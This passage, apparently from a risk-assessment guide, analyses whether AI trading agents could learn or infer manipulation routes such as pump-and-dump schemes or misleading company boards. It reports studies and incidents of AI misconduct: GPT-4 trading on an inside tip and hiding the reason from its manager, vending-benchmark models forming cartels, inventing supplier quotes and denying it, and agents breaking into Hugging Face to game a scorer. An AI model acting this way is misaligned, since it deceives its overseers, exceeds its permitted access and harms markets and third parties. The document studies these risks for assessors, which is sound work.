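Once an agent tries a route, it has to distinguish the route's profit from the ordinary movement of its positions. Suppose each attempt adds the same average amount to the agent's return, the effect, while unrelated price movements add random noise with a known standard deviation. The average of n independent results has a standard error of noise/√n. For the effect to stand z standard errors away from zero, the agent needs

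n = (z × noise / effect)²

trials. Two standard errors is a common threshold, and 2% is a reasonable figure for the daily noise in a single share. The table uses both.

| Average effect of one attempt | Trials needed | Time at one trial per trading day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,600 | Over six years |
| 0.5% | 64 | About three months |
| 1% | 16 | About three weeks |
| 5% | 1 | One day |

Because the formula squares the ratio, halving the effect quadruples the number of trials. The noise is only the part of the price movement that the agent cannot explain. An agent that can observe the whole market can subtract the market's movement. If that reduces the noise to 1%, an effect of 0.1% takes 400 trials instead of 1,600.

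These figures are optimistic. They assume that the trials are independent, that the route works equally well each time, and that the agent already knows what it would earn without the route. If it has to learn this baseline from experience, it needs about 3,200 trials with the route and as many without. An effect that averages two standard errors from zero will also fall short of the threshold in half of all samples. To pass it five times in six, the agent needs about 3,600 trials even when it knows the baseline. Real prices also make large moves more often than a normal distribution predicts, so a single 5% gain could easily have another cause.

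An assessor should enter the average effect of an attempt, not the gain from a successful one. If a cancelled mine would lower a share price by 10%, but the agent's selling raises the chance of cancellation by only one percentage point, the average effect is 0.1%. The agent would then need over 1,600 trials to notice the route.

Delay also adds noise. Over 21 trading days, daily noise of 2% accumulates to about 9%. An agent that could detect a 5% effect in one trial by holding its position overnight would need about 14 trials if it had to hold for a month. Run one after another, those trials would take more than a year. The agent would also need 14 boards with comparable decisions, because it can't ask the same board to reconsider the same mine 14 times.

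### Learners that never notice

A learning agent does not usually collect 1,600 results and then test them. A Q-learner with a fixed learning rate keeps adjusting its estimate towards the latest result, so old results fade and the estimate never settles completely. If each reward arrives at once, random noise leaves the estimate with a standard deviation of

noise × √(α / (2 − α))

however long the agent trains. With a learning rate α of 0.01 and noise of 2%, this is about 0.14%, which is larger than an effect of 0.1%. The agent's preference would keep switching back and forth even after a million trials. To bring the error down to half the effect, the developer would have to set α at about 0.00125, which would also make the agent slower to learn everything else.

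The agent must also keep trying the route while it learns. With an average effect of 0.1% and noise of 2%, an attempt loses money 48% of the time. A few early losses can make the agent stop trying the route permanently. The same bias made the programs of Dou and colleagues cautious.

### A manipulation that exists but is hard to find

Tsaknaki and colleagues varied the noise in an experiment with their pump-and-dump agent, which buys and sells over 21 steps and must finish with no shares. If the agent trades v shares at step t, with v negative for a sale, the market price changes from S(t−1) to

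S(t) = S(t−1) + θ sign(v)|v|^δ + σξ

where ξ is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and σ is the volatility. The agent's own trade takes place at S(t−1) + κv. The term with θ is lasting price impact, and setting δ at 0.1 makes it rise very slowly with the size of the trade. The term with κ is a cost that grows with the size of each trade and disappears afterwards. They set θ at 0.0001 and κ at 0.0003.

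The random moves average to zero, so σ doesn't appear in the formula for the expected profit of a fixed plan. A profitable manipulation therefore exists at every level of volatility. Tsaknaki and colleagues prove this for plans that use one buying speed and one selling speed, and search numerically for better plans that vary the speed.

The agent had none of these formulas and observed only its holdings, the step number and the price. It mixed purchases and sales at first, then settled on its pump and dump within 500 episodes, or 10,500 steps. Tsaknaki and colleagues then tested the learned strategy in 1,000 new simulations at each of three volatility levels.

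| Volatility per step (σ) | Agent's average profit | p-value | Trials needed to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 | 0.40 | About 5,800 |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 | 0.010 | About 730 |
| 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | About 380 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the strategy's true average profit were zero. The last column applies the sample-size formula to the reported test statistics. At the highest volatility, the agent's average profit was the largest of the three, but 1,000 simulations were too few to distinguish it from luck. Even the strategies calculated with full knowledge of the market failed that test, with p-values of 0.48 and 0.58. So neither the agent's owner nor a regulator could have told from 1,000 attempts whether the agent had learned a manipulation.

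Tsaknaki and colleagues based the highest volatility setting, which is the realistic one, on Microsoft's daily volatility, adjusted for the time a large order usually takes. The middle setting is less than a fifth as volatile. The clear successes came at settings less volatile than the realistic one.

Learning by trial and error did have an advantage over the rival method, which had to estimate θ, κ and δ from simulated orders. At middle volatility, the estimates from 500 orders were so inaccurate that the rival method lost money on average. With 5,000 orders, its average profit was slightly positive, but profit differed significantly from zero in only 5% of repetitions, about what chance alone would produce. At the lowest volatility, with 5,000 orders, the rival method earned more than twice as much as the learning agent. So an agent doesn't need an accurate model of a market to exploit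 it, though a good model helps when volatility is low.

Tsaknaki and colleagues conclude that whether a manipulation exists is a different question from whether a learner can discover it in practice. They claim only that a learner can find some existing opportunities, not that learning creates them. The same distinction applies to outside routes, so an assessor who has shown that a route would be profitable on average still has to compare its effect with the noise and with the number of attempts the agent will get.

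The reward formula, which favours buying, complicates this evidence. At each step, the agent received

S(t)v − κv²

The first term has the opposite sign to cash flow, because buying costs money. In this model, a strategy and its mirror image earn the same profit, but the sign of S(t)v determined which direction the agent learned. The agent also had to finish with no shares, so it had only the size and timing of its trades left to learn.

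The agent does seem to have learned something about trade size. At a price of 1, the single-step formula would give a purchase far above the 15-share maximum, yet the agent's trades became smaller during training. The experiment is still only weak evidence that the agent came to pump and dump because it was profitable, which is what discovery requires.

### Searching without noise

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, used a genetic algorithm to search for profitable trading plans. The algorithm ranked candidate plans by profit, then created new ones by combining and randomly altering the best. Each plan was a list of 800 choices among three options. The other traders in the simulated market responded to price changes, and some of them followed trends. After 15 million simulated runs, the algorithm had found a pump-and-dump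 pattern that drew in the trend followers, although nobody had told it to manipulate the market.

Random search could not have found this pattern, because there are about 10³⁸² possible lists of 800 three-way choices and 15 million runs would cover almost none of them. The genetic algorithm succeeded because intermediate progress was again rewarded. A partly formed pattern already earned slightly more than its competitors, so it survived and later changes could improve it.

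Mizuta also made small advantages easy to detect by using the same random numbers in every run. Any difference in profit between two plans therefore came from how they traded, and a single run of each revealed even a tiny advantage. A live trader can't replay the same day with one order changed. The algorithm may also have fitted its plan to those particular random numbers. Mizuta ran the whole search only once, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a search would end in manipulation.

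*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) addresses part of this weakness. It uses an evolutionary method to train a small neural network with 530 parameters to trade against 20,000 simulated investors who follow recent price trends. The network's only reward was the return on its portfolio after 2,000 trading days. It learned to accumulate shares, push up the price, sell slowly and start again, completing about nine cycles. It made money in all 20 tests, each run with a different set of random numbers, and its average return was 37.7%.

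The network could wash trade, which means buying and selling at once to create the appearance of demand. But when Zhou and colleagues removed the effect of wash trading on prices, the cycles continued and average returns rose slightly. The form of price impact mattered more, since in their analysis self-sustaining cycles disappear if impact rises in proportion to order size.

Evolutionary methods need a great many runs to compare alternatives, and each run represents eight years of trading. The large-position agent makes one decision a day and would not operate long enough to repeat such a search in a real market. If it discovers anything this way, it will almost certainly do so in a simulator, where it can discover only what the simulator includes.

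### Why backtests hide outside routes

When Mizuta ran the same algorithm as a backtest, where its trades no longer moved prices, the algorithm did not discover how to manipulate the market, because its plans could no longer make money by attracting trend followers.

An agent cannot discover outside routes by trial and error in a recording, because the board has already approved or cancelled the mine, whatever the agent does. Its attempts to influence the board have exactly zero effect, and the number of trials in the sample-size formula grows without limit as the effect approaches zero. More data or a better algorithm makes no difference. The agent can still learn to predict the board's decisions from a backtest, and that may lead it to take the positions it would need for an outside route.

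Many modern training environments improve on a plain backtest by letting the agent's orders trade against recorded ones. Lejmi used one to train agents on Polymarket contracts that pay out according to whether Bitcoin rises or falls over five minutes. The agents' offers compete with the recorded orders and fill against them, but the recorded traders never react, and the recording already contains each contract's outcome. Only another learning agent in the same market reacts to an agent's offers. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) says that its replay also omits the feedback that occurs in live markets when others adjust their quotes.

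*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026), which has a co-author at Jump Trading, argues that simulators must show users how the market responds to their orders, because a simulator that ignores this response overstates profits and understates risk. A firm that uses a more responsive simulator will get more reliable estimates of its trading costs, but it will also make it possible for its agents to learn spoofing and pump and dump. An agent trained there still cannot discover a route outside the market by trial and error, because even a perfect simulation of an order book contains no directors, journalists or thermometers.

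If a developer adds part of the outside world to the simulator, the agent can learn routes through that part. Byrd, for example, first trained his posting agent without the ability to post, in a simulated market where another trader bought or sold according to the mood of a social media feed. When he then let the agent choose the mood of posts in that feed, its average daily profit rose by about half. The agent had no information about what its actions meant, and it trained on a single hour of trading, repeated only five times.

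That is very little experience, and the evidence that the agent learned to use the feed is uncertain. Average daily profit across nine securities rose from about $533 to $803, but individual results varied by well over a thousand dollars for most securities. If the 180 trials in each version were independent, the difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors. Profit rose for seven securities and fell for two. Byrd tested the agent on the same hour it had trained on and reports no significance test. Comparing results for the same stock on the same day might strengthen the finding, since much of the variation probably comes from differences between days.

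An assessor should therefore ask for a list of everything in the simulator that responds to the agent. If the list includes a news feed, a lender that reacts to share prices or a company that cancels projects, the agent may have learned to influence them before it placed a real order. If the list includes only an order book, the assessor can rule out trial and error in training as the source of an outside route, but the agent could still find one by inference, which needs no trials.

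### Learning in live markets

An agent that keeps learning after deployment trains in the real world, which includes company boards, newspapers and weather stations. If its actions can influence events outside the market, they now have real effects that it can notice. A safety test at launch is therefore weak evidence of how the agent may behave a year later.

Regulators have seen little evidence of live learning in trading. When AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, reviewed firms' trading algorithms in 2023, it encountered no reinforcement learning and found that the algorithms could take only a limited range of actions. It warned that its observations could soon be out of date. A Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) press release, carried by Finextra in November 2022, had already described something closer to live learning, an algorithm called Aiden Arrival that gains experience in real time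 over "hundreds of thousands of decisions". RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* says that the platform learns from its experience in the market and adjusts to changing conditions as it trades.

These are a company's descriptions of its own product. They don't establish whether Aiden changes its policy during live trading or adapts within a policy it learned earlier, and it could discover a new route only by changing its policy. Aiden also carries out clients' orders, so it probably rarely holds a position long enough to gain from a change in an outside event.

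The total number of decisions an agent makes is a poor guide to whether it would find the route by trial and error. With 200,000 independent trials of one action, an agent could notice an effect smaller than 1/200 of the noise. But if only ten of its 200,000 decisions might have influenced a board, it has only ten trials of that route. For an agent that only trades, most decisions are too small to influence anyone outside the market, and large experiments cost real money.

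Firms can also limit discovery by turning off exploration before deployment, as Hall assumed they would. The agent then learns only from variation in its ordinary trading, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. For example, if it usually sells a mining company's shares after bad drilling results, and boards often cancel mines after the same results, its selling will precede cancellations and earn a profit whether or not it influenced anyone. To learn whether its selling affects boards, the agent would have to sell at times when it normally wouldn't. An agent that ignores this problem may still learn to sell more heavily, and so begin to influence boards without having discovered that it can.

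### When many copies share experience

Copies of an agent that pool their results can gather evidence much faster than a single agent. Lejmi ran 64 copies of a simulated market at once and combined their experience in each update, over a total of 3.2 million steps. If 64 live copies each tried the same route once a day with independent results, they would collect the 1,600 trials in 25 trading days, while a single agent would need over six years.

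Pooling makes small effects easier to detect, but it helps much less with trying the route in the first place. Sixty-four copies would shorten the random search through a thousand actions from 170 million years to about 2.7 million, so a blind search for a long sequence would still be impractical. Abundant experience also doesn't ensure profit. Lejmi did not establish a positive average result for any of his models on markets not used in training, although he trained each configuration only once.

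Live copies can also produce correlated results, a problem that simulated copies can avoid. Lejmi's copies drew different recorded markets at random, while 64 copies trading on the same afternoon are exposed to the same news and many of the same price movements. If the noise in their results has a correlation of 0.3, they provide as much information per day as about three independent agents. Collecting the equivalent of 1,600 trials would take two years instead of 25 days. Spreading the copies across unrelated markets would help, as would subtracting shared price movements.

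It also matters whether the copies experiment separately or together. If one copy sells a company's shares as an experiment while the other 63 trade normally, the result reflects only that copy's small influence on the board. If the program makes all 64 run the experiment at once, their combined selling may be large enough to influence the decision. An effect of 0.1% from one copy could become as much as 6.4%, which would show in a single trial. An assessor who has tested one copy therefore also needs to know whether the others share its experience and whether they experiment together.

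## Judge what the agent already knows about the outside world

An agent that can predict how a false report would affect a company can work out the profit before issuing one, and it may make only one attempt. A huge number of possible actions, noisy prices and boards that respond slowly all hold back an agent that learns from results, but they matter much less to one that reasons from what it knows. The assessor therefore has to judge the agent's world model, meaning what it has learned about how its surroundings respond to actions.

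### Planning without a trial

To infer an outside route, an agent has to know how the event responds to its action and how the price responds to the event. Suppose the tool-using agent has sold the copper company's shares short at 100. It believes that the directors have a 10% chance of cancelling the mine, that a misleading report would raise the chance to 40%, and that a cancellation would lower the share price by 10. The expected gain from sending the report is

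(0.4 − 0.1) × 10 = 3 a share

before costs. An agent that learned only from monthly results, with noise of 9%, would need about 36 attempts to notice a gain of that size.

The estimates can be rough. If the report costs the agent 1 a share, the plan makes money on average as long as the report raises the chance of cancellation by more than ten percentage points. The agent could overestimate the effect almost threefold and still profit on average. Cheap actions such as messages leave the most room for error, and selling shares to influence a board leaves much less because the trades are expensive.

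An agent that compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted profit will tend to pick one whose profit it has overestimated, with no earlier trial to correct the mistake. It may send a false report to directors who would never have believed it. That isn't discovery as defined here, because it isn't profitable, but the directors still receive the false report. An assessor who cares about harm should count failed attempts as well as profitable ones.

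### What the agent's inputs contain

The order-book agent receives only orders and trades, so a merger announcement appears in its data as a price jump, much like the jump that follows a large purchase by a fund. Outside events are part of the noise. The agent may learn that jumps are more common at certain times of day and use this to trade better, but nothing in its inputs represents a director or a newspaper. A larger network or another year of training wouldn't help, because the information isn't in the data. The Dutch trading firms in the survey that Hall cited gave their models roughly this kind of input.

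The large-position agent may receive more data, such as company accounts and a daily count of news stories. From these it could learn that share prices fall when firms cancel projects. It also needs to know how share prices affect boards' decisions, which is harder to learn from records because a history of prices and decisions doesn't show how many boards would have changed their minds over the price alone.

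A language model's training text covers companies, journalists, regulators and past frauds. Unlike a price history, much of that text reports what people did and what happened next. A newspaper account of the Emulex hoax reports that a man issued a false press release and the share price collapsed, whereas the price history shows only an unexplained crash and recovery. From such accounts, a model can learn the effect of a false press release without issuing one.

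These accounts are a biased sample. Newspapers and courts mostly deal with frauds that worked well enough to attract attention and were then detected. Hoaxes that nobody believed and manipulations that nobody noticed leave little trace. A model that learned from this record could easily misjudge its chances of succeeding and of getting caught.

The model's general knowledge also stops at the date of its training text, so it doesn't include which board will vote on a mine next month. An agent with a web browser can look that up. Read-only web access may therefore supply the only fact missing from a plan, even though the access itself doesn't let the agent influence anyone.

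### What the world-model theorems prove

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind prove two results about how much an agent must know to perform well. They consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision. The agent's regret is the amount by which its expected reward falls short of the best possible. They then change how the environment works, tell the agent what has changed, and ask whether its regret stays low without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment.

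According to the theorem, in almost all environments, an agent with low regret across a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. That is, someone could reconstruct from its decisions which variables influence which, and how strongly. The reconstruction becomes exact as regret falls to zero.

Suppose an agent forecasts the copper company's share price from newspaper reports about the mine. Normally the reports and the price move together, and the agent can forecast well without knowing why. Then its operator tells it that this week's gloomy report is a forgery that investors believed. If reports move the price, the agent should forecast a fall. If the reports and the price both just follow the drilling results, it should forecast no change. An agent that keeps getting such cases right must know how the reports affect the price, which someone would also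 need to know to move the price with a forged report.

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any objective that depends on the variables in the model, with no further data. This formalizes the idea that an agent can plan an action without first trying it. An agent that learned its model while forecasting could use the same model for a different purpose if somebody changed its objective.

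The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, so it covers forecasting and classification but not a trading agent that can change the event it is betting on. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such agents, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, makes this extension.

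Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do change their surroundings. Their agent accepts goals, such as reaching a certain state, or completing several sub-goals in order. It can handle up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. Anyone who can consult the agent's policy can then extract an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

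|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that it can't pursue together. Its first move shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and a series of such choices narrows down the probability, much as a series of bets reveals the odds a gambler believes in. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The extracted model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some of them.

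If an agent handles 101 sub-goals with δ at 0.2, and a board has a 10% chance of cancelling a mine, the formula allows the estimate of that chance to be wrong by up to 4.7 percentage points. If the agent's selling raises the chance to 11%, the theorem doesn't guarantee that its policy reflects the difference. The agent would have to handle nearly 10,000 sub-goals to bring the error in each estimate below half a point. With fewer, it might still know about the effect, but its competence wouldn't prove it. Richens and colleagues make the same point about rare events, which even a capable agent may not have had to learn.

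They also prove that an agent needs no world model if it pursues only goals that its next action must achieve. Nobody could recover even part of a model from such an agent's policy. An order-book agent that optimizes only for the next second's profit is close to this case.

### Why skill at trading doesn't imply knowledge of boards

The 2025 theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities never change and that the agent sees everything relevant. A company meets none of these conditions, except perhaps the first. The board may never revive a cancelled mine, directors retire and their replacements may decide differently, and outsiders don't see the board's discussions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see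 only part of their surroundings.

Even if every assumption held, the theorem would apply only to the environment in which the agent has proved competent. If that environment consists of order books, the agent must have a model of order books, but it can trade very well without knowing that mines exist. The 2024 theorem is limited in the same way because it requires low regret when the outside variables themselves change. An agent that has only coped with changes in trading volume hasn't shown that it knows what directors do. Richens and Everitt add that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data doesn't determine.

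The 2025 theorem also requires an agent that can pursue many different goals, though a well-chosen set of n goals is enough for the proof. It does not cover a program that has learned a single policy for making money. A language-model agent that takes instructions in words comes closer to meeting this requirement. Even then, Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem shows that the policy contains a model of the environment, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

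An assessor therefore can't use the theorems to determine whether a particular trading agent knows how to influence a board. But the theorems do imply that an agent able to handle long and varied tasks in the business world must have some usable picture of how businesses respond.

### Pricing agents that had read about price wars

Experiments with language models give more direct evidence. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had separate copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms in the simulated market that Calvano's group had used for Q-learning. Every period, each copy received its costs, the notes it had written to itself, and a record of prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 periods. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The copies could communicate only through their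 prices.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods each. In one, they repeated that the model should avoid anything that undermined profitability. In the other, they told it that a firm usually sells more when it charges less than its competitor. Prices settled above the competitive level under both versions, and the first led to higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's.

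Calvano's Q-learners settled on high prices only after long training. GPT-4 did so without any training in this market, so it must have already known something useful. Its written plans suggest that it knew to avoid price wars. Of the 88,419 sentences in those plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

A model's notes can be a poor guide to why it acted, so Fish and colleagues tested whether these notes affected its prices. They rewound the runs to early periods, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set the next price. It chose substantially higher prices than it had without that sentence. Avoiding a price war was therefore one reason for the high prices, but probably not the only one, since so few sentences mentioned it.

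GPT-4 applied a general lesson to the market rather than an accurate model of it. Under the first version of the instructions, some runs ended with prices above the monopoly level, which costs both firms money. Fish and colleagues report that their findings also hold for the newer GPT-5.2. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a separate 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models with lasting memory divided several markets among themselves, again without communicating directly.

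All of this happened inside markets, and the response that mattered came from a competitor, but the speed carries over to events outside markets. A model that has read that competitors retaliate can act on that knowledge within a few dozen decisions, and it has also read about how boards and newspapers behave. A pricing game can't show whether what the model has learned about them is accurate enough to make money.

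### A trading agent with a tip

In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023), GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio for a firm that needed better results. It received an inside tip about a coming merger and knew that the firm's management disapproved of insider trading. Without being told to do either, it traded on the tip and then consistently hid the real reason from its manager.

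GPT-4 did not have to trade on mergers to learn that the target's shares usually rise, so this is a clear case of profit by inference. But the agent traded on a tip from the researchers and had no influence on the merger itself. The study is better evidence about what a model will do with a forbidden opportunity than about whether it would find one.

Byrd's posting agent is the reverse case. It influenced what other traders read, but it found its strategy by trial and error, without using the language model's knowledge of people.

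### Vending machines and price cartels

Newer models have had more freedom in a simulated business. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and dealing with customers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that some suppliers are adversarial and that the headline score is an average over five runs. According to TechFeed, the model starts with $500 and is scored only on its final bank balance. A single run can take 6,000 messages. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

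Futurism reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 played in the Arena, it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied doing so.

In July 2026, Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to sell drinks that cost each of them $1.50. Sol proposed that nobody should sell below $2.15, and once the others had agreed, it became the cheapest seller by cutting its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. The move depended on predicting how the others would respond to an email, and Sol didn't need to learn it through a long series of failed cartels.

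Opus 5 proposed or joined similar schemes and broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi (counts from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*). It still finished behind Sol. TechFeed puts the final balances at about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi.

Cartels and truces involve other sellers, so they stay inside the market. Negotiating with suppliers came closest to influencing events outside it. Opus 5 invented competing quotes to get better terms, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes another Anthropic model doing the same. In each case, a false message changed, or was meant to change, a decision by someone outside the retail market, and the sender stood to profit. A trading agent that sent a lender a misleading letter would be doing something very similar. However, the simulation had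 no shares and no company whose decisions moved a price.

The system prompt in the spring 2026 tests complicates the comparison, because it told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. A model might reasonably treat this as a game in which bluffing is allowed, as it is in poker. But a fund manager could easily write the same sentence, and a model that behaves well only when its instructions are carefully worded isn't safe to deploy with careless ones. The tests are good evidence of what these models know how to do, but weaker evidence of how often a model would do it with real companies and a more restrained prompt.

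### Knowing a route and choosing it

An agent that never uses an outside route may not know about it, may know about it but never think of using it, or may consider it and decide against it. An assessor who watches only the agent's trades can't distinguish these cases. They call for different precautions, because an agent that doesn't know about the route stays ignorant until somebody gives it new information, while an agent that decided against it can change its decision when a prompt is worded differently.

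Fish and colleagues incidentally showed that mentioning a fact a model already knows can help change its behavior. Only their second set of instructions said that a lower price wins sales. The model with the first set consistently gave the right answer when asked about this, but it charged more than the model with the second set. So a trading agent that has never considered writing to a board may start to do so after its operator adds a harmless remark about how closely directors follow the share price.

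Legal knowledge can discourage an agent from breaking the law or help it do so. A model that has read about securities fraud learns both that it is a crime and how people have committed it. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later moved towards similar coordination, proposing to divide up products or set price floors. Its knowledge of the law didn't stop it and might have helped it choose a less obvious arrangement.

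The reason an agent refuses to mislead a board matters as much as the refusal. It may refuse because it treats lying as wrong, or because it expects to be caught. In the second case, it loses its reason to refuse once it believes that nobody is looking. In trading, that belief would often be correct, because an agent that profits by influencing a board's decision may leave no evidence except a well-timed position.

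### Whether training on profit wears refusals down

Developers train commercial models to refuse harmful requests, and there is evidence that this works. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 took part in price cartels less than its predecessors, and that Andon Labs found no instance of the deception that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had used. Misconduct also doesn't guarantee good results. Anthropic's Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most runs of Andon Labs' tests but still underperformed, according to Distill Intelligence. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, told Sky News (*Claude Opus 4.6*, 2026) that the final stages of training usually make good behaviour stick in the models people use, although nothing makes them intrinsically well behaved.

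Progress has not been steady. Opus 4.8 also earned less than its predecessors, which gives operators a reason to prefer a different model. In Andon Labs's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by that much about one time in ten. But Fable 5 also sent emails about coordination at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate, even after adjusting for its higher total number of emails. According to TechFeed, Anthropic announced Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models only days before reports of the model's behaviour in the Arena appeared. A model can have a low average rate of deception across many tasks and still deceive often in competitive business.

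These models were responding to an instruction, and none had received further training on vending-machine profits. A fund that trains its agent on trading results would add pressure from the training itself. Suppose the agent takes a forbidden route in 1% of the cases where one is available, so the odds are 1 to 99. If the route is profitable, each round of training might multiply those odds by 1.1. After 49 rounds, the agent would take the route more than half the time. At one round a month, that would take about four years, but a simulator could run 49 rounds in an afternoon.

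The starting rate is critical in this example because an agent that refused every time would never earn the extra profit, so training would have nothing to reinforce. An agent with a 1% violation rate would pass 100 tests more than a third of the time, so an assessor who sees no violations in 100 tests can't tell it from an agent that always refuses. The developer could also penalise violations during training, but only those that somebody detects.

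Capable models that are concerned about their score can act far outside their task. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to learn how an automated scorer would judge them. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. The agents weren't trading, but many of them joined the attack after recognising that it was outside the scope of their work. An agent's understanding of its limits is therefore not enough to keep it within them.

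The order-book agent never faces this choice because it has no knowledge to act on. An assessor should assume that an agent built on a current language model knows the common routes through messages and news, and should treat its restraint as something that can change over time. Evidence of that restraint is reliable only for the conditions under which it was collected. A model that refused to mislead a supplier under a cautious prompt in May may have a new prompt and five months of profit-based training by October, and it will still know how to mislead a supplier.

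## Combine the answers for three example agents and test the result

The answers to the five questions differ among the order-book agent, the large-position agent and the tool-using agent. The table is based on three assumptions: the order-book agent has a cap on its total position, both reinforcement learners use a discount factor of 0.99, and nobody has to approve the tool-using agent's messages.

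| Question | Order-book agent | Large-position agent | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a profitable outside route exist? | Rarely. It trades one stock, and few outside events pay off within seconds. | Yes. A short position gains if a board cancels a good project. | Yes. It can also buy options or contracts that depend on one decision or reading. |
| Do its actions reach the event? | No. Its position is too small to move the share price enough for directors to notice. | Yes. Its sales can lower a share price for days. | Yes. It can write to directors, lenders and journalists. |
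| Does the reward credit the action? | No. A profit one trading day later has practically no weight. | Partly. A profit 21 trading days later keeps 81% of its value, but a month of price noise obscures it. | Partly. The monthly profit includes the gain but doesn't show which message caused it. |
| Would trial and error find the route? | No. Its simulator contains no directors, and its live trades don't affect them. | Unlikely. It makes about 250 decisions a year, and few of them test the same route. | Unlikely. It gets 12 scores a year and could write almost anything. |
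| Does it know enough to infer the route? | No. It sees only orders and trades. | Unlikely. Its data may show that cancellations lower share prices, but not that low prices cause cancellations. | Yes. Its training text describes companies, directors and past frauds. |

Lack of reach blocks the order-book agent, and its short horizon would still block it if somebody removed the cap. The smallest change that would get round both obstacles is to its reward. Suppose the firm adds to the agent's reward the value of a contract that settles on a benchmark calculated from the stock's closing trades. The agent's ordinary orders could then raise its reward within seconds, without any new action, a longer horizon or knowledge of companies.

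The large-position agent has too few informative trials. A developer could fix this by giving the simulator a company board that reacts to the share price, perhaps just to make it more realistic. The agent could then collect in minutes the trials that would take years in a live market, though what it learned would be profitable there only if real boards behaved the same way.

None of the five conditions blocks the tool-using agent. Only its training to refuse harmful actions and the wording of its instructions restrain it, and an operator can change the wording in a minute. If a person had to approve every message, lack of reach would block most of the agent's routes. Exempting routine correspondence from approval might be the smallest change that would restore them.

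### How the conditions interact

For a profitable route, the conditions combine roughly as follows:

discovery = reach and [(credit and exploration) or knowledge]

Knowledge can replace exploration because an agent that already expects a letter to lower the share price doesn't have to discover that tactic by chance. It also replaces much of credit assignment, since the agent doesn't need a later reward to learn that the letter worked. But the agent's goal must still cover the period when the profit arrives. A model told to maximise this month's profit has no reason to start a plan that pays in three months.

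An agent that lacks reach can't make up for it with knowledge or a long horizon. If influencing an event earns the agent Δ after n steps, that influence is worth γⁿΔ now, where γ is the discount factor. When none of the agent's actions affects the event, Δ is zero, so the product is zero for any γ. An agent may know which forged report would alarm a board, but it can't use that knowledge if it has no way to send the report. Knowledge can, however, help an agent find reach that the developer overlooked, such as a public complaints form on a regulator's website.

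Extra actions help an agent that can plan, but they can hinder one that learns by trial and error. A Q-learner with access to email has an enormous number of useless messages to try. A language model can write a message that a director would take seriously without trying the useless ones first. A developer who sees a simple learner do nothing harmful with a new tool therefore learns little about what a language model would do with it.

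### Why multiplying the probabilities misleads

Estimating a probability for each condition and multiplying them works only if the conditions are independent. In trading agents they usually aren't, because one design decision affects several conditions at once.

Suppose one agent in ten uses tools and has a 90% chance of meeting each of three conditions: reach, a long enough horizon and sufficient knowledge. The other nine have a 5% chance of meeting each. The average chance of meeting any one condition is then 13.5%, and cubing that average gives a 0.25% chance of meeting all three. But the tool-using agents meet all three 73% of the time, so the true figure for the whole group is about 7.3%, roughly 30 times higher.

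Multiplying can also overstate the risk. A firm might have half its agents trading every second, with plenty of trials but a short horizon, and the other half trading daily, with few trials but a long horizon. Each condition then holds for half the agents, so multiplying gives a quarter that meet both, when in fact none do.

The same mistake can occur with copies of an agent. If each of 64 agents had an independent 1% chance of discovering a route this year, the chance that at least one would do so is 47%. If they are copies of one language model with the same instructions, that chance may be much closer to 1%, but all 64 could then use the route in the same week. An assessor should judge one design at a time and estimate how likely each condition is given the answers for the earlier ones.

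### Planting a known route

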